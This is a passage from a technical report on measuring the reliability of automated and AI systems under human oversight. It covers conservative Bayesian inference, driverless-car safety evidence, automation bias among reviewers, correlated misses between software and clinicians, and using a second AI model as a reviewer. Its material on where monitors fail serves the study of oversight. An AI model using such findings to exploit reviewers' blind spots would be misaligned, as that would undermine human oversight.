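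After 100,000 payslips without an error, both estimates are about 100 times lower, but one is still ten times the other. That ratio shrinks only when errors appear. If the reader makes 10 errors on 10,000 payslips, the estimates are 0.110% and 0.101%. Until errors appear, the lender should calculate its risk with both priors. If the two results lead to different decisions, the lender needs a good reason for choosing one prior, such as the record of similar software.

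### Why near misses matter

The same method works for the propagation probability. Suppose the lender has logged 40 failures, of which its barriers stopped 34 and the system executed six. A uniform prior gives a Beta(7, 35) posterior, with a mean of 17% and a 95% interval from 7% to 29%. If every executed failure causes harm, a lender with 30 failures a month and a loss of $50,000 per harmful case should expect to lose about $250,000 a month. The interval corresponds to expected losses of about $107,000 to $438,000 a month.

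The estimate depends on the 34 near misses as well as the six executed failures. If staff log only half of the near misses, the log contains six executed failures out of 23, and the estimate rises from 17% to 28%. Undiscovered failures make the estimate too low. If ten more bad loans went out unnoticed, the true count is 16 out of 50, and the estimate should be 33%. The lender can use seeded errors to estimate how many failures its reviewers miss.

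It can also be hard to tell whether something was a near miss. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) discusses a monitor that can override a driverless car's planned action. If the monitor brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary. To find out which, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it. Similarly, a borrower who was refused a loan might have repaid it. A lender that counts every refusal as a near miss will underestimate its propagation probability.

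The log also needs to record whether each monitor failure was a missed danger or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad show that without this distinction, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the log cautiously.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may have grounds for a belief such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000" but not for a full prior distribution over failure rates. Peter Bishop and colleagues developed *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation. The method updates every prior that fits the stated belief with the evidence and reports the most pessimistic result, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to the probability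 that a robot in an unsafe state will fail catastrophically, which is very close to a propagation probability.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) applied the method to driverless cars. They imagined a company that aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers and is 90% sure, before any road tests, that it has succeeded. They calculated how far its cars must drive without a death before the company can be 95% sure that they are at least as safe as human drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the US in 2013.

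The worst prior puts 90% of the probability exactly at the company's target death rate and the other 10% just above the human rate. These two rates are as close together as the company's belief allows, which makes them as hard as possible to tell apart.

The company starts out 90% sure that its cars are good, which is odds of 9 to 1. To be 95% sure, it needs odds of 19 to 1, so a record without deaths must be about 2.1 times (19 ÷ 9) as likely if the cars are good as if they are bad. This takes 69 million miles. Good cars would drive that far without a death about 99% of the time, and bad cars about 47% of the time. If the company were only 10% sure at the start, the ratio would have to be 171, which would take 476 million miles.

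The smaller figure is therefore only as reliable as the company's initial 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers can verify separately, but they acknowledge that justifying strong enough beliefs is an unsolved problem. The method also cannot show that the cars are safer than the target, however far they drive, because the stated belief does not cover lower rates.

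Even one death greatly increases the mileage required. To claim a rate below 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, a company that was 90% sure at the start would need 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior. The worst prior is now one in which good cars almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the cars are bad. The 3.9 billion figure also depends on a limit that nobody can measure. Zhao and colleagues assumed that no car could do better than one death in 10¹⁵ miles. If that limit were one in 10¹², their formula would require about 2.2 billion miles.

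An assessor must also find the worst prior separately for each question. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the prior that gives the lowest confidence in a limit may not give the highest expected failure rate, and that using the wrong one makes the result too optimistic. A lender with a cautious upper limit on its failure rate therefore needs a separate calculation for its expected loss.

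### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Zhao and colleagues were responding to a well-known argument from the RAND Corporation, a US research organization. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. If the cars had the same death rate as human drivers, the chance of n miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, showing it would probably take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot prove that such cars are safe before their release.

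Their calculation uses no prior. Its "95% confidence" means that cars more deadly than human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of such a good record, not that the cars have a 95% probability of being safe. Under the conservative method, a company that was 50% sure at the start would need about 273 million miles, almost the same distance.

Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will protect people in driverless cars too. By RAND's figures, showing that driverless cars match the human rate of reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles without a crash. Counting crashes is much more practical, but to draw conclusions about deaths, an assessor must assume that a crash is as likely to kill someone when no human is driving. Driverless cars may crash in different ways and respond differently afterwards,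 as Cruise's car did when it dragged a pedestrian.

There is now much more evidence on crashes. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three such crashes, compared with 58 for human drivers.

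The total is close to RAND's 275 million miles, but it does not settle the question about deaths because RAND's figure is for miles without a death, whereas Waymo's category includes serious injuries. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyze fatal crashes separately.

The company's figures have some independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found that Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). With so few crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 60% to 76%. The researchers also had to judge which crashes a person would normally have reported to the police,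 and different judgments would change the result.

Insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Together, these results are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer crashes and injuries in the cities where they operate.

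Outsiders cannmake the same comparison for other companies' cars, because companies must report crashes to the federal government but not the miles they drive. IIHS says that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. The institute counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and ten involving Zoox cars, but could not calculate a crash rate for either company.

### Sharing evidence between sites

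Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but its cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there. On that evidence alone, the 95% upper bound is about 35 serious crashes per 100 million miles, higher than the human rate of 22. Combining all five cities gives a much more precise estimate but assumes that they are equally risky.

As a compromise, a *hierarchical model* gives each city its own rate but assumes these rates come from a common distribution, which it estimates from all the cities together. The less data a city has, the more its estimated rate moves toward the average.

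For a simple version, suppose each city had driven another 50 million miles at the average rate of 1.1 serious crashes per 100 million miles. This adds about 0.55 crashes to each city's count. The mileages below are Waymo's, and the crash counts follow from its published percentages:

| City | Million miles | Serious crashes | City's own rate per 100 million miles | Rate with sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
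| Phoenix | 92.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 2 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

Atlanta's estimate is closer to the average than Los Angeles's because Atlanta's record contains less evidence. The weight of 50 million miles is invented. A full model would estimate it from how much crash rates differ between cities, but three crashes provide very little information about that, so the prior would matter here too.

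Sharing evidence also requires the sites to be similar in the ways that affect risk. None of these cities gets much snow, so even a very precise average for them would be a poor guide to winter driving in Minneapolis. A small hospital could use larger hospitals' evidence on a sepsis model, but only if its patients and record-keeping are similar to theirs.

### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same while the evidence accumulates. A software update or new inputs, such as a redesigned payslip, can change it. The lender may never have enough evidence if it discards its old test results after every update, but if it keeps them all, it assumes that the update did no harm.

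One option is to give the old results less weight. If the lender counts its 1,000 error-free payslips as 200, a uniform prior gives a mean error rate of about 0.5% and an upper bound of about 1.5%. But the choice of 200 is a judgment.

The lender can also estimate the chance that the update made errors more common. Suppose the old error rate was 0.1%, and the lender thinks there is a 10% chance that the update raised it to 2%. After 100 payslips without an error, that chance falls to 1.6%. If the lender instead feared a rise to only 0.2%, the same result would lower the chance to just 9.1%. A short test after each update can therefore detect a large increase in the error rate but not a small one.

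Past trends are not enough to show that a new version is safe. Zhao and colleagues used 51 months of Waymo test data to predict how far its cars would go before a human driver next had to take over. They consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but not for showing that a system meets a strict safety requirement. If an update greatly increased the failure rate, the forecast would not change until the next failure.

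Salako and Muhammad describe two extensions of conservative inference that deal with change. The first lets an assessor carry over evidence from before an update if there are grounds to believe that the update was an improvement. The second applies to expanding a fleet in stages, so that fewer people are exposed to the risk while evidence is limited. The same principle applies to relaxing human review.

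Waymo's long-term average can hide a change in the crash rate. Its estimated reduction in injury crashes was 80% at 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and is now 82%. If one faulty version doubled the injury-crash rate for 5 million miles, it would add only three or four crashes to a total of about 180. Waymo would need to track each version separately to notice the problem, and even then it would have only a few crashes as evidence.

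## How often do human reviewers catch errors, and which do they miss?

The lender can estimate a reviewer's *detection rate*, the share of wrong outputs shown to her that she catches, much as it estimated the payslip reader's error rate. If she catches 60 of 100 known errors, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval from about 50% to 69%. This calculation assumes that her chance of catching an error stays the same, but in experiments that chance varies with reviewers' experience, the effort a correction takes and the advice on their screens.

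### Experiments with wrong AI advice

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. A loan officer who approves a bad loan because the software recommended it makes an error of commission. A nurse who overlooks sepsis because no alert went off makes an error of omission.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with the general public. Members of the public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time and cadets 3.9%. The experiment did not test for errors of omission.

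Radiologists did far worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the "clearest experimental estimate" of the bias in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
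|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct AI suggestions presumably helped, so these gaps overstate the harm of wrong ones compared with reading without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* did include an unaided baseline in its study of 223 healthcare professionals, and wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy significantly below it.

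The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labeling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people who liked AI also corrected fewer. If a loan officer can approve with one click but must fill in a form to object, the form probably lowers her detection rate.

Reviewers may not notice that they are missing errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident even when they missed defects that gave no visible sign. They had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal a particular fault.

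Some of this research probably overstates the problem for professionals. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine had online workers do tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. Studies of this kind that did find it had much weaker evidence. Still, the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment were experts reading mammograms and showed the bias, so expertise does not reliably prevent it.

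*Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. For example, highlighting the income line on a payslip would let an officer spot the extra zero in seconds, while a fluent paragraph about the applicant's finances might make the wrong figure more convincing. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also reduces over-reliance.

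### Rare errors and busy reviewers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection problem. A reviewer finds each output more or less suspicious. Wrong outputs tend to seem more suspicious than correct ones, but the two groups overlap, so she has to decide how suspicious an output must seem before she objects.

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 claims, ten of which are wrong. With a low threshold for stopping a claim, she might stop 84% of the wrong claims and 16% of the right ones, which is about eight errors caught and 158 false alarms. With a higher threshold, she might stop 50% of the wrong claims and 2% of the right ones, which is five errors caught and about 20 false alarms. In the standard model, her skill is the same in both cases. When errors are rare, a reviewer whose manager complains about delays has good reason to choose the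 higher threshold, which lets half of the errors through.

In experiments, the problems reviewers look for are seldom as rare as they are at work. Fewer than 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, so each reader would have to examine more than 3,000 mammograms to see 30 cancers at the natural rate. Researchers therefore use a much higher proportion of cancers, which may make readers more alert than they are at work.

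Workload can lower the detection rate even when the reviewer is conscientious. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) argues that complacency is too simple an explanation for automation bias. A reviewer may cut her search short for lack of time, or treat the absence of an alert as evidence that all is well. She may also require stronger evidence before acting without an alert, because she expects the software to flag anything serious. A more sensitive alarm can make things worse, since it usually raises more false alerts, which leave her less time for everything else.

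Gaube and colleagues add that people are bad at staying vigilant through long periods of passive monitoring. Some employers make this worse by setting productivity targets that reward reviewers for accepting AI outputs quickly.

A reviewer who rarely does the task herself may also lose the skill to judge it, though the evidence for this is less direct. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people with fluent AI help felt that they understood the material well but learned the least. A one-day experiment can't show what happens to a loan officer after two years of approving recommendations. She might become careless or learn where the software tends to go wrong, and the lender would have to measure her detection rate again to find out.

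### When the machine and the reviewer miss the same errors

The insurer's automatic check lets through 796 wrong scores in every 100,000 claims. Suppose the insurer adds a person who reviews every claim that passes. She sees only the extracted data, not the original documents. Extraction errors often look plausible in that data, so she misses 70% of the wrong scores they cause and 20% of the others.

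| | Wrong scores that pass the check | Reviewer misses | Final escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction wrong | 600 | 70% | 420 |
| Extraction right | 196 | 20% | 39 |
| Total | 796 | 58% | 459 |

Of the 2,180 wrong scores, 459 escape both the check and the reviewer. The check misses 36.5% of all wrong scores, and the reviewer would miss 47.5% if she saw them all. The insurer could have multiplied these averages and expected only 378 escapes. That prediction is too low because the check and the reviewer both do badly on the same kind of error.

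The general formula comes from looking at one case at a time. For a case x, let m(x) be the probability that the machine fails and h(x) the probability that the reviewer fails. If the machine's result on that case does not affect the reviewer, the probability that both fail is m(x) × h(x). The overall probability is the average of this product over all cases. The *covariance* of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, so

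P(both fail) = P(machine fails) × P(reviewer fails) + covariance of m(x) and h(x)

For the insurer, 55% of wrong scores come from extraction errors and 45% do not. The average product is 0.55 × 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.20 × 0.20, or 0.2105. The product of the averages is 0.365 × 0.475, or about 0.1734. The covariance is the difference, about 0.0371. Multiplying it by the 2,180 wrong scores gives the missing 81.

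A covariance of zero means the failures are independent on average. It is positive when the machine and the person tend to fail on the same kinds of cases, and negative when they tend to fail on different kinds. Suppose another reviewer works from the original documents and misses 40% of extraction errors and 57% of the others. Her average miss rate is the same 47.5%, but only about 351 errors escape. An insurer that hired reviewers on average scores alone would see no difference between the two.

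### Ten years of mammography research

Researchers at City University in London studied this dependence in breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram and a clinician (the reader) decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) began with a model in which the reader examines the mammogram before looking at the software's marks. A suspicious area then goes unnoticed only if both the reader and the software miss it, so the covariance formula applies. The model separately counts cases where the reader notices the area but wrongly judges it harmless.

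They doubted that readers would reliably work this way. If the marks influence the reader, her chance of missing a cancer depends on what the software did, and the formula's assumption fails. Their second model therefore uses two miss rates for the reader:

P(reader misses) = P(reader misses | software marks it) × P(software marks it) + P(reader misses | software misses it) × P(software misses it)

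They applied it separately to easy and difficult cancers, using invented figures of a realistic size:

| Cancers | Share in screening | Software misses | Reader misses if software marks it | Reader misses if software misses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader misses 18.9% of all cancers. In a trial where 20% of the cancers were difficult, she would miss 23.5%, so the trial would overstate her miss rate in ordinary screening. The model can correct for the different mix of cancers, provided readers behave the same way in both settings.

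It also implies that improving the software on difficult cancers helps the reader more than improving it on easy ones, even though easy cancers are nine-tenths of the total. A tenfold cut in the software's misses on easy cancers lowers the reader's overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, while the same cut on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. The software's output changes the reader's miss rate by four percentage points on easy cancers and by 50 on difficult ones. Even with perfect software, the reader would still miss 16.6% of cancers, unless the software also changed how she worked.

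Measuring such rates requires more examples of software failure than an ordinary trial provides. In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 readers 60 cases with the software's output. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the software had missed 20 of those cancers. The readers caught only 52% of the cancers, so the researchers ran a second study in which 19 other readers saw the same cases without the output.

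| Cancers | Number | Caught with software output | Caught without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Not marked at all | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The last column shows shared difficulty. Those readers never saw the software's marks, yet they caught 90% of the cancers it had marked correctly and only 46% of those it had left unmarked. The further drop from 46% to 21% is the apparent effect of the output itself. (The difference on correctly marked cancers could easily be chance.)

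Readers who saw the software's output also correctly cleared more of the healthy patients whose mammograms had no marks, 94% compared with 88% for readers without it. This suggests that they took the absence of marks as reassurance, which made them more accurate on healthy patients but less accurate on patients with cancer. They had some reason to trust the software, because they had used it in an earlier trial where it found most cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. Of the ten who later completed a questionnaire, four thought that it had missed the same proportion as in the earlier trial.

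The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the difference may come from the readers. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films. Without those six, readers still caught fewer cancers with the output (61%) than without it (73%). The experiment is good evidence that wrong output can mislead experts, but the 52% is a poor estimate of detection in a clinic, where cancers are far rarer and the software misses fewer of them.

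Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) then reanalysed that earlier trial in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*. Fifty readers had each judged 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, both with and without the software, and the original analysis had found no significant effect on average. They estimated the software's effect for readers of different skill and cancers of different difficulty.

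The software raised the 44 less skilled readers' detection rate on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 2.8), or roughly 32 more detections in nearly 2,000 readings. It lowered the six best readers' rate on the 15 difficult cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), or roughly 13 fewer detections in 90 readings.

This was an exploratory analysis, and the researchers drew the boundaries between groups after seeing the results. The group of six readers was also small. They qualified by scoring well without the software, which may have been partly luck, so their scores would probably have dropped somewhat anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues think this had little influence, but only a new trial with groups chosen in advance could settle the question. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* later reported part of the same pattern. AI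 suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the gain.

The trial also allows a rough estimate of the covariance in real data. The software missed 18% of the easier cancers and 73% of the difficult ones. Working without it, the 44 less skilled readers missed 10% and 71%. Multiplying the overall averages suggests that a reader and the software would both miss 8% of the cancers, but calculating each group separately gives 14%. The researchers had sorted the cancers by how many readers missed them, so the readers' two rates had to differ, but nothing forced the software's rates to differ in the same direction. (Povyakalo and colleagues give two totals for correctly marked cancers, 41 and 45. This estimate uses 41, the only one they split by difficulty.)

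### What seeded errors can measure

If the insurer hides 100 known extraction errors among its real claims and the reviewer catches 30, a uniform prior gives a detection rate of about 22% to 40% for such errors. With the other figures fixed, there would be roughly 400 to 510 final escapes a year. The insurer can't make this estimate from ordinary records, because they include the errors she caught but not the ones she missed.

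The result depends heavily on which errors the insurer plants. If it plants only scoring mistakes, she catches 80%. If it copies the mix of errors among all wrong scores, she catches 52%. But the check removes many of the scoring mistakes before claims reach her, so she catches only 42% of the real errors she sees. An insurer that relied on the 80% would expect her to miss 159 errors instead of 459. It should plant each kind of error separately and weight the results by how often each kind gets past the check.

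Seeding errors can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. About one in 124 of the claims that reach the reviewer is wrong. If the insurer plants one more error in every 100 claims, she sees more than twice as many as usual and may become more alert, especially if she knows about the test. Alberdi and colleagues cite a comparison in which mammographers' accuracy on a test set was only weakly related to their accuracy at work. Planting errors less often would affect her behavior less, but it would take longer to get a precise estimate.

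And the insurer can only plant errors that somebody has thought of, so a high detection rate for misread invoices is weak evidence that reviewers would catch a fault nobody has seen before.

### Facebook's CLARA system

On a large platform, nobody knows the right answer for most posts, so reviewers' decisions can't be checked directly. *Improving the accuracy of Community Standards enforcement* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes CLARA, a system Facebook built to address this problem. Several reviewers judge the same post, and a machine-learning model may also score it. From these judgments, CLARA estimates together how common violations are, how often each reviewer makes each kind of mistake, and how likely each post is to break the rules.

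Suppose 10% of the posts sent to reviewers break a rule. Ana catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts, while Ben catches 60% and wrongly flags 20%. If Ana flags a post and Ben clears it, the two explanations to compare are

violation: 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.036

harmless: 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.036

The post is equally likely to be a violation or not. If Ben flags it and Ana clears it, the same calculation gives a 3% chance of a violation. A simple vote would treat both cases as ties.

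Ana's and Ben's error rates are not known in advance, so CLARA estimates them together with the correct answers for the posts. It starts with provisional answers, uses them to estimate each reviewer's error rates, and then uses those rates to revise the answers. It repeats this thousands of times, each time drawing values at random in proportion to how plausible they are. The spread of the draws shows how uncertain each estimate is. A reviewer who often disagrees with otherwise reliable colleagues gets a higher estimated error rate, and her future votes count for less.

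Facebook used these probabilities to decide when to ask for another opinion. If CLARA's confidence was high after two reviews, the post did not need a third. In practice, this took up to 20% fewer reviews than majority voting. The technical paper *CLARA* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2020) also reports that the system's estimates of violation rates remained reliable when reviewer quality changed. Facebook ran these tests itself, and the published curve comparing cost with accuracy used simulated mistakes.

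The basic model assumes that reviewers' errors are independent given the true answer. This assumption fails when a post confuses everyone. For example, if three reviewers all flag a harmless joke in an unfamiliar dialect as a threat, CLARA assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer. Facebook noticed that people's mistakes often depended on the difficulty of the task, so *Crowdsourcing with Contextual Uncertainty* (Nguyen, Shi and colleagues, 2022) lets each reviewer's accuracy vary with a machine classifier's score. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (2024) instead estimates the difficulty of each case from the reviewers' answers.

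Both changes help with difficulty that shows up in the scores or in disagreements between reviewers. If every reviewer and the classifier confidently make the same mistake, the data look the same as if they were all right. To find such errors, a platform needs evidence from outside the group, such as a review by a specialist who knows the dialect or results on seeded posts with known answers.

### A second model in place of a person

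People are slow and expensive, so companies often propose a second AI model as the reviewer. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) tested this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. One model answered all of them and got 52 right. A reviewer without the answer key then accepted or rejected each solution, and the first model could revise a rejected answer once.

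| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| Same model | 41 of 48 | 18 of 52 | 58 |
| Mid-sized model from another family | 27 of 48 | 1 of 52 | 64 |
| Small, weak model | 2 of 48 | 0 of 52 | 52 |

The model that reviewed its own work caught the most errors, but its six-point gain could be due to chance. It also rejected a third of the correct answers. The first model ignored most of those objections but changed three correct answers to wrong ones. The reviewer from another model family caught fewer errors but almost never objected to a correct answer, and its 12-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The weak reviewer doubled the cost and changed no final answers.

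A model may also fail to fix an error that a reviewer has correctly flagged. Tanveer cites earlier research in which 53% to 94% of revisions were still wrong after a correct flag.

This changes if rejected answers go to a person instead of back to the model. With self-review, the person would read 59 answers and the reviewer would miss seven errors, compared with 28 answers and 21 missed errors when the other model reviews. Self-review looks better here if missed errors are serious, but only because almost half of the original answers were wrong. If 2% of 10,000 outputs were wrong and the reviewers kept the same rates, self-review would send the person about 3,560 outputs, of which only about 171 would be wrong. The other model would send about 300, of which about 113 would be wrong. These figures are rough, because one false rejection among 52 answers is too few to estimate a rate reliably.

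Using both models would help most if they missed different errors. Self-review accepted seven wrong answers and the other model accepted 21. If their misses were independent, about three errors would get past both, but the number could be anything from zero to seven. Tanveer does not report how many errors both accepted, so the covariance of their misses is unknown. He cites a benchmark in which teams of different models were up to 44% more accurate than equally expensive teams of one model. This could be because different models make different mistakes, or because each model in a mixed team gets the job it is best at.

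The study is a pilot with one answering model, and the reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution. About 16% of the reviews from the other family's model were unreadable and counted as acceptances, so that model might catch more errors in a better setup. The mathematics problems each have one right answer, unlike many loan or moderation decisions.

A company can measure the overlap by giving both models a sample of outputs with known answers and counting the errors that both miss. It should also consider what information the second model receives. If the insurer's second model receives only the extracted data, it will probably miss many of the same extraction errors as the check and the human reviewer, no matter which company built the model.

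## How much human review is worth its cost?

The insurer's reviewer misses 58% of the wrong scores that reach her, but she could still be worth paying, because one wrong claim can cost far more than one review. Whether she is depends on how often claims are wrong, how many errors she catches, how much each catch saves and how much her time costs.

### The review threshold

Let p be the probability that a case is wrong, d the reviewer's detection rate, L the loss she avoids by catching an error, and c the cost of one review. On average, a review saves p × d × L. It is worth its cost when that exceeds c, or when

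p > c ÷ (d × L)

Suppose a review costs $20 and each error caught saves $10,000. The reviewer catches 337 of the 796 errors that reach her, so d is 0.423 and the threshold is 20 ÷ 4,230, or about 0.47%. The average risk is 0.80%, so it pays to review every claim. For 100,000 claims, review costs $2,000,000 and prevents $3,370,000 of losses, a net gain of $13.70 a claim. (The automatic check has already stopped 1,384 of these claims, so the real bill would be slightly lower.)

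If the reviewer's detection rate fell by half, the threshold would rise to about 0.95%, and reviewing everything would lose about $3 a claim. If the insurer instead took her 80% detection rate on planted scoring mistakes as her overall rate, it would set the threshold too low, at 0.25%, and pay for many reviews that cost more than they save.

L is the loss that a review prevents, which may be less than the size of the mistake. If the insurer can later recover half of a wrong payment, catching it early saves only the other half. If L excludes claimants' losses, the threshold will be too high from their point of view.

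L also varies from claim to claim. At the same detection rate, reviewing a claim for a possible $500 error is worth the cost only if the claim has at least a 9.5% chance of being wrong, while a 0.05% chance is enough for a $100,000 error. The insurer should therefore rank claims by p × L, not by p alone.

Reviewers also overrule correct outputs. If a reviewer wrongly stops a share f of the correct claims, and each of these mistakes costs W, a review pays when

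p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × W

Suppose the reviewer stops 2% of correct claims, and each of these mistakes costs $200 in delay and complaints. The threshold rises to 0.57%, and the gain from reviewing every claim falls to about $9.70 a claim. If each mistake costs $1,000, the threshold is 0.94% and reviewing every claim loses about $6 a claim.

### Reviewing only the riskiest cases

If the insurer cannot tell which claims are more likely to contain errors, it should review all of them or none, because every review has the same cost and the same average benefit. If a flag separates risky claims from safe ones, reviewing only the risky ones can be worthwhile. For example, a flag might mark the 10% of claims that contain 70% of the errors.

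| Policy | Reviews | Errors caught | Errors left | Net gain per claim | Net gain if detection halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review all claims | 100,000 | 337 | 459 | $13.70 | −$3.15 |
| Review flagged claims | 10,000 | 236 | 560 | $21.60 | $9.80 |
| Review none | 0 | 0 | 796 | $0 | $0 |

Reviewing only the flagged claims is the cheapest policy, even though it lets through 101 more errors than reviewing everything. Each review of an unflagged claim would cost $20 and save about $11. The table assumes the reviewer is equally good at both kinds of claim. She might do better on flagged claims, where one in 18 is wrong, or worse if most flagged errors are hard to confirm.

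Reviewing only the flagged claims makes sense only if they contain enough of the errors. If the flag marks 10% of claims but these contain less than about 47% of the errors, the unflagged claims are still risky enough to review, and the insurer should go back to reviewing every claim.

Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested AI tools on six kinds of financial paperwork and calculated how much of their output a person would have to check to keep the remaining errors to 1%. When the tools gave no confidence rating, reviewers would have to check everything because they had no basis for skipping anything. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, the share fell to 49%. Having the tools recheck their own work reduced it to 44% but took more than twice as long as the plain version.

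Ahuja set the confidence cutoffs on half of the cases and tested them on the other half. The remaining errors stayed within 1% in 17 of 20 setups without the recheck and 16 of 20 with it, so even a tested cutoff sometimes exceeds that limit. If Ahuja had chosen the cutoff knowing the errors, the 49% would have looked like 40%. Most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than real ones, so the tools probably performed better than they would in practice.

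The stated confidence was a weak signal. Without the recheck, its area under the curve averaged about 0.63 (0.5 would be random), about the same as the sepsis model's in the Michigan study. In the standard signal detection model, a flag with that area would put only about a fifth of rare errors in the tenth of cases it ranked riskiest. The insurer's flag would need an area of about 0.90.

Flags on agents can be poor too. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, something flagged a deviation in only 31%. *Jev-LiteMAS* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on errors that researchers planted. A cheap decision model caught 91% to 95% of the deliberately corrupted outputs and passed whatever it flagged to a more expensive language model. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so insurers should test a flag on their own past mistakes.

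### Review needed for a fixed reliability

A hospital may find it hard to put a dollar value on a wrong answer but easier to say how often the answers must be right. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, fix a reliability target and look for the cheapest review policy that meets it. The researchers, most of them at the company Scale AI, gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence, and answers below a cutoff counted as going to a clinician. The reliability of the combined arrangement is

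share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

The researchers chose each system's cutoff using half of the questions, aiming five points above the target reliability to allow for chance. They then tested the cutoff on the other 375 questions. A system qualified only if the lower end of its estimated reliability range was above the target.

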